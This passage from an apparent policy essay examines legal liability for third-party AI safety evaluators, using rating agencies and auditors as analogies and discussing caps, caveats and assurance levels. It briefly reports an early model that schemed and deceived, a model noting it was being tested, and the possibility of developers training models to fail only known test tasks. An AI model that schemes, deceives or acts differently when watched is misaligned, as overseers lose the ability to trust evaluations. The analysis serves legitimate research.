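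Moody's and S&P dominated the market, and every major agency refused to consent. If one had consented, sellers could have turned to it, and the others might have had to follow. Sellers also needed a rating. Regulation AB did not require one, but it required disclosure when a sale depended on one, and sales did because investors and other regulations relied so heavily on ratings.

Refusing also cost the agencies almost nothing, because they withheld only permission to print their ratings in a prospectus and could still collect their fees for the ratings. Suppose an agency charges $400,000 to rate a $500 million offering. If one offering in 200 fails, with losses of $200 million, and investors win half of their lawsuits, the agency's expected liability is $500,000 per offering. It could cover this by raising its fee to $900,000, which sellers could probably afford, since the extra $500,000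 would be only 0.1% of the money raised. But once the SEC let sellers leave ratings out of the prospectus, they had no reason to pay extra for an agency's consent.

The SEC was unwilling to let the market stop. Its staff cited uncertainty in the asset-backed market and the protections that investors get from registration. Many sellers could have turned to private offerings, where section 11 doesn't apply to anyone, so insisting on the agencies' liability could have left investors without section 11 claims against the sellers and banks as well. Registered offerings of residential mortgage securities had already nearly vanished. They fell from $12.2 billion in 2008 to zero in 2009 and reached only $200 million in 2010, according to the Federal Register release.

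#### Could AI evaluators do the same?

AI evaluators are at least as scarce as rating agencies were. If a legislature copied section 11 and made evaluators liable whenever a developer named them in a safety report, METR and a few others could end the practice by refusing consent to be named. METR would lose no fees by doing so. An evaluator could also keep testing for developers in private, as the agencies kept rating bonds, but the public would no longer see the findings.

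Few laws require AI developers to get an outside evaluation, so an evaluator's refusal would not stop a release or create a standoff for a regulator to resolve. Developers would go ahead without the evaluator, or with one that had agreed to stay anonymous. The rating agencies' refusal froze a market and made the newspapers, but evaluators could withdraw without anyone outside the industry noticing.

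California's November recommendations would change this by requiring independent testing. If only three organisations were licensed to do it and all of them rejected liability, the state would have to hold up every frontier model or waive the rule, much as the SEC did. But the hypothetical evaluator, which has little to lose in court, might accept terms that a large consulting company would reject, leaving the state with an evaluator that could pay almost nothing in damages.

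Officials might hold out longer than the SEC did, because customers waiting for a new AI model can keep using the old one, while lenders lose a source of money for new loans when asset-backed offerings stop. Developers would still press hard for a waiver, since a company like Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing that future sales must pay for.

Lawmakers could avoid some of the problems of 2010 when they draft the rule. Dodd-Frank exposed the agencies to expert liability one day after it was signed, which left them and their customers no time to negotiate higher fees or find a willing newcomer. A longer transition would help, and so would a government institute that could run the required tests if private evaluators refused. The rule could also make evaluators liable for the tests they carry out, whether or not they agree to be named. Section 324A of the Restatement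 already works this way for physical injuries, so an evaluator can avoid that liability only by declining the work.

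## Does the threat of lawsuits make test reports more careful or only more guarded?

The rating agencies escaped expert liability by refusing to let sellers name them. An evaluator that keeps publishing can instead protect itself by writing reports that give a claimant little to quote. Defensive assurance means hedging, disclaiming or narrowing a report to avoid being sued rather than to inform its reader. It resembles defensive medicine, in which doctors order extra scans partly so they can defend themselves in court. Unlike a needless scan, which still gives the patient some information, a defensive report can leave its reader knowing less.

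The evaluator in the hospital case could have protected itself in several ways:

- It could warn that every model it tests might help attackers. Nobody could then sue it over a wrong clearance, but developers and officials would soon ignore its warnings.
- It could clear the model and add that nobody except the developer may rely on the report.
- It could test only the abilities that the developer listed, even if early results pointed to a danger elsewhere.
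- It could state that the model completed 6 of 40 hacking tasks and leave readers to decide whether that is dangerous.
- It could turn down the models that look most dangerous, which are the ones that most need testing.

### Why saying less can be cheaper than checking more

A claim over a mistaken report depends on what the report says, so an evaluator can reduce its exposure either by checking more or by asserting less. Suppose a free disclaimer halves the hypothetical evaluator's chance of being held liable. With $5 million in assets and a 2% risk of a wrong clearance followed by harm, its expected loss falls from $100,000 to $50,000. Under strict liability, the thorough test would also save it $50,000 but would cost $200,000.

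The disclaimer also makes the thorough test less valuable to the evaluator. Once the evaluator has halved its exposure for free, the test saves it only $25,000. Under Shavell's version of negligence, the saving drops from $100,000 to $50,000.

Richer firms face the same temptation. Under strict liability, the thorough test pays for itself once a firm has $20 million, but a disclaimer raises that threshold to $40 million. A firm with $30 million would therefore run the test if disclaimers didn't work and skip it if they did. A firm that could pay the full $100 million would use the disclaimer and still run the test, because the test would save it $500,000.

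Halving is a generous assumption when the claimants are injured strangers like the hospital patients, who never agreed to any disclaimer. Narrowing the scope of its work protects an evaluator better against such claimants. Section 324A of the Restatement bases liability on the service a person undertook, so an evaluator that never agreed to test for a danger can argue that it had no duty to find it.

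Guarded wording is also attractive because good work is an unreliable defence. Chang's *Does Litigation Experience Improve Audit Partners' Audit Quality?* (2026) cites a finding that a high-quality audit is not enough by itself to stop people suing the auditor when a company fails. It also cites studies which found that auditors who had warned of the failure paid less in damages.

AI evaluators are less likely than auditors to raise false alarms, because they depend on developers for access and often for computing credits. A report that reaches no conclusion avoids both an alarm, which would displease the developer, and a reassurance that may prove wrong, which would worry the evaluator's lawyer.

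Removing liability would not necessarily make reports blunter. *Compliance Gatekeepers* (Shapira and Eckstein, 2024) examines the law firms and consultants that companies hire to design and check their compliance programmes. These advisers rarely face lawsuits, even after enormous failures. Shapira and Eckstein argue that managers often don't want a thorough inquiry and may be paying for plausible deniability, while the advisers want to keep the business. A vague report can therefore suit a client even when nobody fears a lawsuit.

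### What auditors did when the threat fell

Auditing provides better evidence than AI does, because researchers can compare auditors' warnings with what happened next. An auditor who seriously doubts that a client can stay in business for another year adds a "going-concern" warning to the audit report. Auditors can err by failing to warn about a company that then goes bankrupt or by warning about one that survives. Investors are much more likely to sue over a missing warning.

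Coffee listed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 among the reasons American auditors had less to fear from the courts. Geiger and Raghunandan (2001), in *Bankruptcies, audit reports, and the Reform Act*, examined the last audit reports of 383 public companies that went bankrupt between 1991 and 1998. They adjusted for each company's size, financial stress and loan defaults, and for the delays before the audit report and the bankruptcy filing. Auditors were less likely to have warned about companies that went bankrupt after the Act than about similar companies that went bankrupt before it.

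*The 1995 Reform Act and Auditor Litigation* (Geiger, 2001), a summary for practising auditors, reports that the decline was concentrated among companies with low financial stress, where auditors have the most discretion. The result is also surprising because the same Act wrote the profession's rules on going-concern warnings into law, which should have encouraged auditors to warn.

The study can't show whether liability made auditors more careful or only more cautious, because every company in it went bankrupt. Suppose an auditor has 100 struggling clients, 20 of which will fail, and warns 60 at random for fear of lawsuits. On average, it warns 12 of the 20 that fail. If it becomes less afraid and warns only 40 at random, it warns 8 of them. The share of failures with a warning falls from 60% to 40%, but investors lose no information, because the warnings were random, and 16 healthy companies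 avoid a damaging warning.

Another difficulty is that *Central Bank of Denver* was decided only a year before the Act, and *Auditor Settlements of Securities Class Actions* (2017) treats the two as separate setbacks for investors' claims. A comparison of the years before and after 1995 mostly captures the effects of both, along with the long economic boom that followed. The study is therefore better evidence about a weaker threat of lawsuits in general than about any one provision of the Act.

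A later Supreme Court decision, *Stoneridge v. Scientific-Atlanta* (2008), made it harder for investors to sue outsiders, such as accountants and banks, over a company's fraud. Brown, Heron and colleagues (2022), in *StoneRidge Investment Partners v. Scientific Atlanta*, studied the decision because it reduced auditors' legal risk without an accounting scandal that would have damaged their reputations at the same time. Share prices of companies audited by the four largest firms fell by about 0.4% in response, or $14 million for a company worth $3.2 billion. Investors evidently valued the chance to sue a rich auditor, though they may have cared more about compensation than about audit quality.

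The large firms then became more willing to accept and keep clients with a high risk of lawsuits. Auditors charged such clients less and gave them fewer going-concern warnings, according to the study's summary in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Has Decreased Litigation Risk Changed U.S. Audit Firm Behavior?* Brown and colleagues interpret the fewer warnings as lower audit quality, but auditors might also have dropped warnings they had given only to protect themselves. The ruling also came just before the worst of the financial crisis, which changed the risk of failure for almost every company in the sample.

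The change in client selection is more informative for AI. If auditors accept risky clients when the threat of lawsuits weakens, they presumably refuse some when it strengthens. Refusal can be useful in accounting because a listed company that no reputable firm will audit is in serious trouble, but an AI developer that no evaluator will test can usually release its model anyway.

### When being sued improved the work

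Chang's study of Taiwan can separate care from caution better than the American studies, because it includes companies that survived. Taiwanese audit partners sign their reports and are personally liable for them. Chang identified partners whom a public investor-protection body had sued between 1999 and 2023. She then looked at their clients, excluding the companies that the lawsuits concerned.

Partners who have been sued should miss fewer bankruptcies whether the lawsuit made them better at judging clients or only more guarded, but they should raise more false alarms only in the second case. The table shows how often each group warned about financially distressed companies.

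| Audit partners | Warned companies that went bankrupt within a year | Warned companies that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Never sued | 41.3% | 2.4% |
| Sued later | 41.0% | 3.5% |
| Already sued | 58.6% | 3.1% |

Audit partners caught more failing companies after being sued, and the small change in false alarms was not statistically significant. This supports the view that they had learned something. Their firms also missed fewer failures after their first lawsuit, and Chang suggests that the firms had improved their quality controls. Partners who won in court raised fewer false alarms afterwards, so some of their warnings before the verdict may have been defensive.

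However, sued partners audited only 29 companies that were about to go bankrupt, and warned 17 of them. At the earlier rate they would have warned 12, five fewer. The gap is only marginally significant before adjusting for differences between companies and partners, and the adjusted analysis uses dozens of control variables on 233 cases. Chang also points out that the investor-protection body brings only the more serious cases, so the findings may not apply to auditors facing minor ones.

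Her review describes other studies in which legal exposure improved audits. After a lawsuit against an American audit firm, its clients misstated their accounts less often, with a larger drop among clients of the office involved (Lennox and Li, 2014). American companies' accounts also contained fewer flattering estimates before the companies went public, when their auditors faced the stricter liability of the 1933 Securities Act, than afterwards (Venkataraman, Weber and Willenborg, 2008).

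Other results suggest that auditors respond defensively to the threat of lawsuits. Li, Qi and Zhang (2024) compared American regions by how liberal their federal judges were. Auditors in the more liberal regions were more likely to be sued and paid larger sums. They gave more going-concern warnings and charged higher fees, but their clients' financial reports were no better.

The threat of lawsuits thus seems to make reports both more careful and more guarded. Auditors can become more accurate partly because client bankruptcies keep revealing their mistakes. Chang found the clearest improvement among partners whose client in the lawsuit had gone bankrupt. An AI evaluator gets much less of this feedback, since a model it wrongly cleared may never cause a disaster, or may cause one that nobody traces back to the model. It would therefore learn to write guarded reports much sooner than it learned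 to run better tests.

### What an assurance level tells the reader

Accountants have partly solved the problem of guarded wording by agreeing on what certain words mean. Assurance is the confidence that an independent checker adds to someone else's claim, and international standards such as ISAE 3000 distinguish two levels of it. An ordinary audit provides reasonable assurance, which means the accountant gathers enough evidence to state a positive opinion, for example that the accounts present the company's finances fairly. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. Gies' *Headed for trial?* (2024), from the University of Illinois's business school, notes that people often mistake it for one, and that auditors who follow every standard can still be sued.

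Limited assurance involves less work, often mainly questioning staff and comparing figures. The accountant concludes only that nothing has come to their attention that would make them believe the claim is materially wrong. This wording is honest, though it sounds evasive, because readers can learn from the standard how little checking may lie behind it.

A client can also hire an accountant to carry out a list of procedures and report the findings without any conclusion, but accountants treat this as a separate service that provides no assurance. An auditor who can't get enough evidence must qualify the opinion or formally refuse to give one. The SEC generally won't accept a listed company's accounts if the auditor has refused to give an opinion. An AI developer faces no such consequence when an evaluator declines to reach a conclusion.

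AI evaluation has no agreed vocabulary of this kind. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rise as the auditor gets more access and has to take less on trust.

| Level | Typical work | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months of testing one system, with little internal information | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
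| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with internal documents, staff interviews and repeats of the company's own tests | Problems in parts nobody sampled, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years of monitoring, with full access to models and records | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams, including checks on hardware | Methods of evasion that the designers had never imagined | Several million dollars a year |

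They call the cost estimates very uncertain. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought the two highest levels were not yet feasible.

The hypothetical evaluator's $500,000 fee would buy AAL-1. From that label on the report, the hospital chain would know that the evaluator had mostly trusted what the developer told it. The label would also help the evaluator in court, since a judge could ask whether its work was careful for that level instead of comparing it with a much more expensive investigation. This protection is fair because the evaluator gets it by telling readers something true.

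A developer could still buy the lowest level for a very dangerous model and advertise it as independently audited. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other professions wouldn't count AAL-1 work as an audit. So the levels will change what developers buy only if customers, insurers or lawmakers insist on a particular one.

### The wording of AI evaluation reports

Brundage and colleagues also give a sample conclusion for each level. At AAL-1, an auditor might say that three weeks of testing had found "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". This could be true in the hospital case, either because the criminal exploited a known weakness, so the attack was not novel, or because the model would have failed to help four out of five such criminals, so its help was not reliable.

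Neither word is dishonest, since a three-week test can't support a much stronger claim. But "reliably" means little without a number. A report that the model completed 2 of 40 attacks, with a description of the attacks, would let the hospital chain judge the danger for itself. It would also let a claimant check the evaluator's work, so an evaluator who fears a lawsuit has a reason to leave the numbers out.

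The sample conclusion for AAL-2 is that the auditor repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company had followed its release procedure. This is firmer and easier to verify, but it shows only that the company followed its own rules, which might allow the release of a dangerous model.

#### Reports that name their limits

Evaluators had little reason to fear lawsuits from third parties when they wrote their published reports, so the reports show how cautious evaluators are without that threat. Some are very direct. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model's tests, disclosed that Apollo Research had advised against releasing an early version, even internally, because it schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic later released a different version.

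Apollo was equally clear about its limits in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026). It declined to give a formal assessment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been weak evidence either way. Declining to reach a conclusion can be defensive, but Apollo gave a specific reason, which also warned readers not to be reassured by the tests.

In its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR concluded that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through the routes METR had considered. It listed facts about the model that it had to take from OpenAI, and disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had required review and approval of the text. Both caveats give readers a reason to trust the conclusion less, and a developer's lawyers would hardly have suggested the second. Wijk and colleagues made a similar disclosure when they admitted that fear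 of losing future invitations affected their drafting.

METR also did not take the safest course in its review of Anthropic's July risk report. It agreed that the risk was low, which a claimant could quote against it after a disaster, when it could have described the company's reasoning without endorsing it.

#### Caveats that move the risk

Other limits protect the evaluator more. The Hugging Face investigators' report openly stated that their agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, but the agreement left the most awkward question to the company. If a similar accident happened, the investigators could reply that nobody had asked them about the safeguards. They may have accepted this scope for practical reasons, since they had only six days.

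Similarly, METR earlier insisted that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude. This was accurate, but it also makes it harder to argue that METR had undertaken to protect the public. Readers can't tell from the text whether METR cared more about accuracy or about limiting its liability, and the statement was worth publishing either way, since others were describing the work as an audit.

Very general caveats are harder to defend. The British and American government institutes warned in their joint report on OpenAI's o1 model (2024) that they had worked with limited time and resources, and that more of both might have changed the findings. That is true of any test. But government institutes have little to fear from the courts, and scientists write such sentences out of habit, so a vague caveat isn't proof that a lawyer wrote it.

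### How to read a caveat

Because motives are hard to see, it is better to judge a caveat by its effect. One way is to delete the caveat and check whether the estimate of the danger changes. The table applies this test to four sentences that the invented evaluator might have written.

| Caveat | Does deleting it change the estimate? | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| We tested the model without the extra tools that a skilled attacker would add. | Yes. The real danger is probably higher than the results suggest. | Informs the reader |
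| The developer asked us not to test for biological risks. | Yes. The report is no reassurance about them. | Informs the reader and limits the evaluator's duty |
| The developer is responsible for the accuracy of the information it gave us. | Hardly, unless the report identifies the information and what depends on it. | Shifts blame to the developer |
| No third party may rely on this report. | No. | Shifts risk to readers |

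Comparing several reports by the same evaluator also helps distinguish careful caveats from guarded ones. A caveat that appears unchanged in all of them can't describe the weaknesses of any particular test. A useful caveat usually indicates whether the error would overstate or understate the risk, and it should affect the conclusion. If an evaluator lists five serious gaps and still calls the model safe in its summary, it listed them to protect itself in court.

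Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state the conditions under which its conclusion holds, and the conclusion to lapse automatically when those conditions fail. A clearance might lapse, for example, when the developer connects the model to a new tool. This limits the evaluator's legal exposure, because the evaluator no longer vouches for a system it hasn't tested, and customers know when to stop relying on the report. They also want AI auditors, like financial auditors, to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, rather than just note the refusal and carry on.

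Judges could reinforce this by giving evaluators credit for specific warnings and none for boilerplate. American securities law already contains such a rule, in the same 1995 Act that made auditors harder to sue. It protects companies from some lawsuits over incorrect forecasts if the forecasts came with "meaningful cautionary statements", and courts have refused to count generic ones. Companies have responded by publishing long lists of specific risks, few of which most investors read. An evaluator could bury its one important limitation in a similar list, so a court would also have to consider how prominently the report disclosed it.

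## Would strict liability capped at a multiple of fees work?

Under a negligence rule, an evaluator may write guarded reports partly because it has to think about how careful it will look in court. Strict liability removes that concern, but an evaluator that had to pay for every disaster after a clearance might go bankrupt or refuse the work. In the early 2000s, two American law professors proposed making financial gatekeepers strictly liable up to a limit, though they disagreed about how to set it.

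### A share of the damages or a multiple of the revenue

*Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (Partnoy, 2001) proposes removing the reasonable-care defence that experts have under section 11 of the Securities Act. Gatekeepers would instead owe a percentage of any cash the issuer (the company selling the securities) paid investors in a settlement or judgment. Each gatekeeper would agree its percentage with the issuer in advance and publish it. The law would set a minimum, which might be the gatekeeper's fee or a fixed share between 1% and 5%.

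If an auditor agreed to 10% and the issuer paid $50 million, the auditor would owe $5 million. Gatekeepers would be liable only for their own work, so the issuer's lawyers would generally owe nothing for errors in the audited accounts.

Coffee (2004), in *Gatekeeper Failure and Reform*, proposed making gatekeepers strictly liable up to a limit set by regulators, such as ten times the highest annual revenue the gatekeeper had recently received from the client. Under that limit, an auditor paid $1 million, $3 million and $2 million in three successive years could owe up to $30 million. Because the highest year counts, the auditor couldn't reduce its exposure by cutting its fee shortly before the trouble came out. Coffee would allow gatekeepers to insure themselves, and he would keep a fault-based rule for lawyers.

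Both men wanted to end court arguments over how careful the gatekeeper had been. Partnoy thought firms did a great deal of checking mainly to prepare a defence, and that some frauds weren't worth the effort of finding. At Aurora Foods, managers allegedly fooled their auditors by disabling the accounting software and keeping a second set of books. Uncovering such a scheme would have been very expensive, and so would a trial over whether the auditors should have found it. Under strict liability, a court would have to decide only whether the issuer was liable.

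An AI evaluator would get the same relief, since no judge would have to decide whether three weeks of testing were enough. But it could still protect itself by agreeing to test for fewer risks. Partnoy also accepted that disputes would continue over which losses fell within each gatekeeper's role.

Kraakman had argued that strict liability would make gatekeepers too cautious, and Partnoy replied that this argument left out the possibility of capping the amount of liability. A gatekeeper that knows its maximum loss can set its fee accordingly and look for insurance. Partnoy compared the result to reinsurance, in which insurers divide large risks among themselves by percentages and caps.

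### Pricing the temptation or pricing the harm

Coffee wanted the expected penalty to exceed what a gatekeeper could gain by going along with a fraud. If the fraud has a 10% chance of being discovered, a penalty of ten times the annual revenue from the client costs the gatekeeper one year's revenue on average, which is more than a year's profit. This is true whether the client pays $200,000 or $5 million, so a client can't buy leniency by adding a large consulting contract, as long as the consulting counts as revenue.

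Partnoy (2004), in *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, objected that a penalty set at a multiple of fees depends on the gatekeeper's income rather than the victims' losses. He expected gatekeepers to take too much care over small frauds and too little over large ones. He seems wrong about small frauds if the multiple is only a cap, because an auditor would then owe $100 for a fraud that cost investors $100. He is right about large frauds, and that point matters most for AI.

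He also doubted that regulators could calculate the cap. For Enron's auditor in 2000, a cap of ten times fees would have been about $250 million if based on the audit fee alone and about $520 million if based on everything Enron paid it. A gatekeeper that hopes to keep a client for ten years has far more to gain than one year's revenue, so a multiple of ten may be too low.

Coffee objected to the percentage mainly because it could ruin audit firms. If a company's market value fell by $50 billion, he argued, a 10% share would be $5 billion. Partnoy answered that companies pay out much less than their investors lose. Between 2000 and 2002, the average settlement of an American securities class action was roughly $15 million to $25 million, excluding one of $3.5 billion. A separate study of 1,240 companies put the average audit fee at $1.3 million, so a cap of ten times the fee would be about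 $13 million. Partnoy concluded that a percentage and a multiple of fees needn't differ much in average cost. At his suggested minimum of 5%, an auditor would owe only about $1 million of an average settlement.

These figures also show why a cap at a multiple of fees is reasonable for auditors. The average settlement was about 12 to 19 times the average audit fee, so a cap of ten times the fee is at least of the same order of magnitude as the damages. The hospital attack, however, would cost 200 times the hypothetical evaluator's fee, and a loss as large as the $16 trillion estimate for COVID-19 would be 32 million times the fee.

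Coffee distrusted Partnoy's reliance on contracts for three reasons. The four large audit firms might all offer the lowest share the law allowed, investors might not care about the share during a stock market boom, and a company's managers might prefer an auditor with little to lose. Partnoy thought that a single published number would be easy to compare and would help smaller audit firms compete. But the objection about managers was his main reason for wanting a legal minimum. That objection is stronger for AI. Investors can mark down the stock of a company whose auditor accepts only 1%, but the hospital patients have no such influence over a developer, which would have good reason to choose an evaluator that accepts only the minimum.

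Hamdani's warning about adverse selection applies to both proposals. According to Langenbucher's summary, Hamdani saw three possible results: honest clients leave while the wrongdoers stay, the whole market unravels, or nothing changes. He also considered negligence the best rule if regulators know exactly how much care to require, but regulators of AI testing are far from knowing that.

Partnoy thought Coffee's cap would make adverse selection worse, because a gatekeeper couldn't easily charge suspicious clients more. Every extra dollar of revenue raises a tenfold cap by $10. With a 5% chance of a claim for the full amount, the extra dollar adds 50 cents to the gatekeeper's expected liability. At 10% it adds a dollar, so no fee is high enough and the gatekeeper has to turn the client away.

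### The invented evaluator needs forty times its fee

If liability were capped at ten times its $500,000 fee, the hypothetical evaluator would owe at most $5 million, which is all it owns. The $200,000 test would save it only $50,000, the same as under strict liability with no cap, so it would still skip the test.

To make the test worthwhile, the evaluator would need $20 million at stake, or 40 times its fee. In general, the multiple has to be at least

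m = c / (F × Δp)

where c is the cost of the extra care, F is the fee and Δp is the reduction in the chance of harm. If the model often recognised that it was being tested, so that the thorough test reduced the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, the multiple would have to be 400. By then the test would be worth its cost to society only if the harm exceeded $200 million.

The cap removes the incentive to test thoroughly from richer firms, the ones on which liability works. Under uncapped strict liability for the hospital attack, an evaluator with $50 million would save $500,000 by running the thorough test, and would run it. With the cap at ten times the fee, it would save only $50,000 and would skip the test.

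A regulator could raise the multiple to 40, but the fee wouldn't stay at $500,000. Even after a thorough test, the richer firm would expect to lose 1% of the $20 million cap, or $200,000, which is 40% of its fee. If its ordinary costs are $400,000, it breaks even only at a fee of about $667,000, which raises the cap to about $26.7 million, a third more than the regulator intended. A multiple of about 33 would have been enough, because the fee would then settle at about $600,000 and the cap at about $20 million.

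A cap of ten times the fee would still discourage an evaluator from hiding what it already knows. Suppose it has found that the model can help amateurs break into networks, and the developer will go elsewhere unless the report is clean. If there is a 20% chance that harm follows and someone traces it to the false report, the evaluator expects to lose $1 million, twice its fee. Coffee designed his cap to counter this temptation. But the cap is far too small to affect how much an honest evaluator spends on testing.

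### Evaluators without fees and other ways to set the limit

Coffee's formula caps liability at ten times the fee, so an evaluator that takes no fee from developers, such as METR or a government institute that tests for free, would owe nothing. This makes some sense, because Coffee's penalty is meant to outweigh the client's money and METR gets none. But METR depends on developers for access and computing credits, and the formula doesn't count access.

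Counting the credits as revenue would weaken an evaluator's incentive to test, because using more credits would raise its cap. The Hugging Face investigators used about $400,000 of OpenAI's credits, which would give a cap of $4 million. An evaluator with that cap and a 2% risk of having to pay it would expect to lose $80,000. If a thorough test used another $200,000 of credits and cut the risk to 1%, the cap would rise to $6 million and the expected loss would fall to $60,000. The test would save the evaluator $20,000, half of what it would save if the cap stayed at $4 million.

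Lawmakers could tie the cap to something other than the fee. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to devise a cybersecurity strategy, proposed making software companies liable for vulnerabilities in their products but capping damages at 15% of the developer's annual revenue, according to Lawfare. The table shows how caps with several different bases would apply to the $100 million hospital attack, assuming that the evaluator earns $5 million a year from ten jobs and that the AI developer's annual revenue is $50 billion.

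| Basis for the limit | Most the evaluator could owe | Value of the thorough test if the evaluator can pay | Value if it has $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the fee | $5 million | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 40 times the fee | $20 million | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| 15% of the evaluator's total revenue | $750,000 | $7,500 | $7,500 |
| 10 times the evaluator's total revenue | $50 million | $500,000 | $50,000 |
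| 15% of the developer's revenue | $100 million (the limit of $7.5 billion exceeds the harm) | $1 million | $50,000 |
| 5% of the developer's damages | $5 million | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 20% of the developer's damages | $20 million | $200,000 | $50,000 |

An evaluator with $5 million won't find the $200,000 test worthwhile on any basis unless it buys insurance or someone else backs its liability. The choice of basis matters a great deal for evaluators that can pay.

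Basing the cap on total revenue would have the advantage of reaching evaluators that live on donations. METR's revenue was $13.6 million in 2024, so a cap of ten times revenue would have been $136 million, about 25 times its net assets. Each $1 million grant would raise the cap by $10 million, which donors might not like. A large consulting company would face such a high cap that it would probably move its testing business into a subsidiary, and the cap would then depend on the subsidiary's revenue.

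A cap based on the developer's revenue would roughly track how many people use its models, and so how much harm they could do. But evaluators would then face the most liability when working for the largest developers. They might prefer to work for small ones, although the largest developers' models need testing most.

A share of the developer's damages is the only basis in the table that grows with the harm. At 5%, an evaluator that could pay would run the thorough test once the harm reached $400 million, since 1% of 5% of $400 million equals the test's $200,000 cost. The test is worth that cost to society once the harm reaches $20 million, so the evaluator would skip it too often, but it would run it for the largest harms. The share also works whether or not the evaluator charges a fee, provided that the legal minimum is a percentage. If the minimum were the gatekeeper's fee, Partnoy's other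 suggestion, METR's minimum would again be zero.

### When the developer never pays

Partnoy's percentage applies to the cash that the wrongdoer has paid, so the gatekeeper owes less when the wrongdoer runs out of money. Suppose a developer causes a loss of $1 trillion and its victims collect $200 billion from it. An evaluator with a 5% share owes $10 billion. If the developer's suppliers and lenders take most of its assets first and the victims collect only $20 billion, the evaluator owes $1 billion. If the victims collect nothing, the evaluator owes nothing, or at most a minimum equal to its fee.

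In the breast implant scandal, PIP could pay almost nothing, so a 5% share would have been far less than the millions of euros that French courts ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay under ordinary fault rules.

This is in tension with one of Partnoy's own arguments. He wrote in 2004 that gatekeepers can promise to still be able to pay after a fraud has destroyed the issuer. That promise helps victims only if the gatekeeper's share depends on what the issuer owes rather than what it pays. Lawmakers could do this by applying the percentage to the court's award. In the trillion-dollar case, the evaluator would then owe $50 billion even if the developer paid nothing, which would bring back the ruinous liability that the limit was meant to prevent. The change would make no difference for the evaluator with $5 million.

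Coffee's cap works better in a bankruptcy because it depends on what the client paid before the disaster. But his gatekeeper insures against the client's wrongdoing, so someone presumably still has to establish that the client did wrong. That is easier in securities law, the field both men wrote about, because section 11 makes an issuer strictly liable for a false statement in its offering documents. An AI developer is mostly liable only for negligence, which the hospital patients would struggle to prove. If the developer won its case, the evaluator would owe nothing either, even under a strict liability rule.

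A statute could let victims prove the developer's fault in a lawsuit against the evaluator. The victim and the evaluator would argue about what the developer knew and which precautions it should have taken, without the developer's lawyers and perhaps without its records. That would bring back much of the litigation strict liability is meant to avoid. It would be simpler to make developers strictly liable first, as Weil proposes, and attach the evaluator's share to that liability.

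### Langenbucher's alternative

Langenbucher rejects strict liability for AI gatekeepers for now, including capped versions. She argues that terms such as "fairness" have no settled meaning, and that the public thinks a certificate covers more than the narrow question the gatekeeper answered. Injured people would sue over harms the gatekeeper had never agreed to check for, and she fears it couldn't reasonably defend itself. Gatekeepers would respond by checking far more than is useful.

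She also notes that neither the United States nor Germany made auditors strictly liable to investors after their worst accounting scandals. After Enron, Congress created a board to oversee auditors, put each company's audit committee in charge of its auditor, and barred auditors from selling many consulting services to audit clients. After the fraud at the payments company Wirecard, Germany raised the caps on what auditors owe to the company that hired them and removed the caps for gross negligence, but gave investors no new right to sue. This history shows what legislators were willing to pass, but it is little evidence of whether capped strict liability would have worked, because neither country tried it.

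Partnoy's argument suggests a reply to her point about unsettled standards. Strict liability would spare the patients from having to prove what a careful test would have been. A court would still need to decide whether the evaluator was wrong, which is hard when the evaluator has certified a hiring tool as "fair". The error is much plainer when an evaluator reports that a model can't help amateurs break into networks and an amateur then uses it to do so. Her objection is therefore stronger for compliance audits than for tests of dangerous capabilities. But if no affordable test could have found the danger, strict liability only makes the evaluator an insurer, a role for which a firm with $5 million is poorly suited.

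Her observation that new firms have little reputation to lose could also support either side. Partnoy argues that gatekeepers need liability because reputation is a weak constraint. But a new firm with no reputation usually has little money too, so damages would not discipline it much better than reputation does.

Instead of strict liability, Langenbucher proposes rules on disclosure and governance. AI gatekeepers would publish their testing methods and standards in aggregate, so that officials, competitors and the public could follow how practice was changing. For each client, they would publish only a compact certificate or score, to protect the client's secrets and the gatekeeper's own methods.

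The governance rules would require gatekeepers to be accredited and independent, on the model of the EU's notified bodies. Each client would also need a body similar to an audit committee to deal with the gatekeeper, with members who could translate between programmers, lawyers and directors. In the hospital case, such a committee could have received the evaluator's doubts before the release, although the proposal would not oblige the developer to act on them.

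These rules don't depend on how much money an evaluator has. A firm with $5 million can publish its methods as fully as one with $5 billion, and losing its accreditation would hurt it at least as much. But TÜV Rheinland was a notified body when it approved PIP's implants. Accreditation can screen out incompetent firms more easily than it can make competent ones look at a client's purchase records.

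Disclosing tests is also riskier when they measure dangerous capabilities than when they measure compliance. Langenbucher sees a benefit in companies being able to adapt their products to published standards during design. But a developer that knew the exact hacking tasks could train its model to fail only those tasks, leaving its other abilities intact. Evaluators could publish the kinds of attack they test for, the number of attempts and the passing threshold, but keep the tasks themselves secret. That would give the hospital chain useful information while giving a developer little help in cheating.

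## Who bears the loss under contracts between developers and evaluators?

Partnoy proposed that a gatekeeper and its client agree on the gatekeeper's share of any damages and publish the number. Contracts for professional work usually settle who pays if the work goes wrong, so AI developers and evaluators already divide losses. But they keep the terms private, and the law mostly lets them agree that the evaluator will pay nothing, except in cases of fraud or gross negligence.

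### Four clauses that move the loss

- A limitation of liability caps what the client can recover, often at the amount of the fee. The developer could then claim no more than $500,000 from the hypothetical evaluator.
- An indemnity by the developer obliges it to cover what the evaluator owes to others. If the hospital patients won against the evaluator, the developer would pay.
- Under an indemnity by the evaluator, the evaluator repays the developer for whatever the patients collect from it.
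- A ban on third-party reliance states that only the developer may rely on the report.

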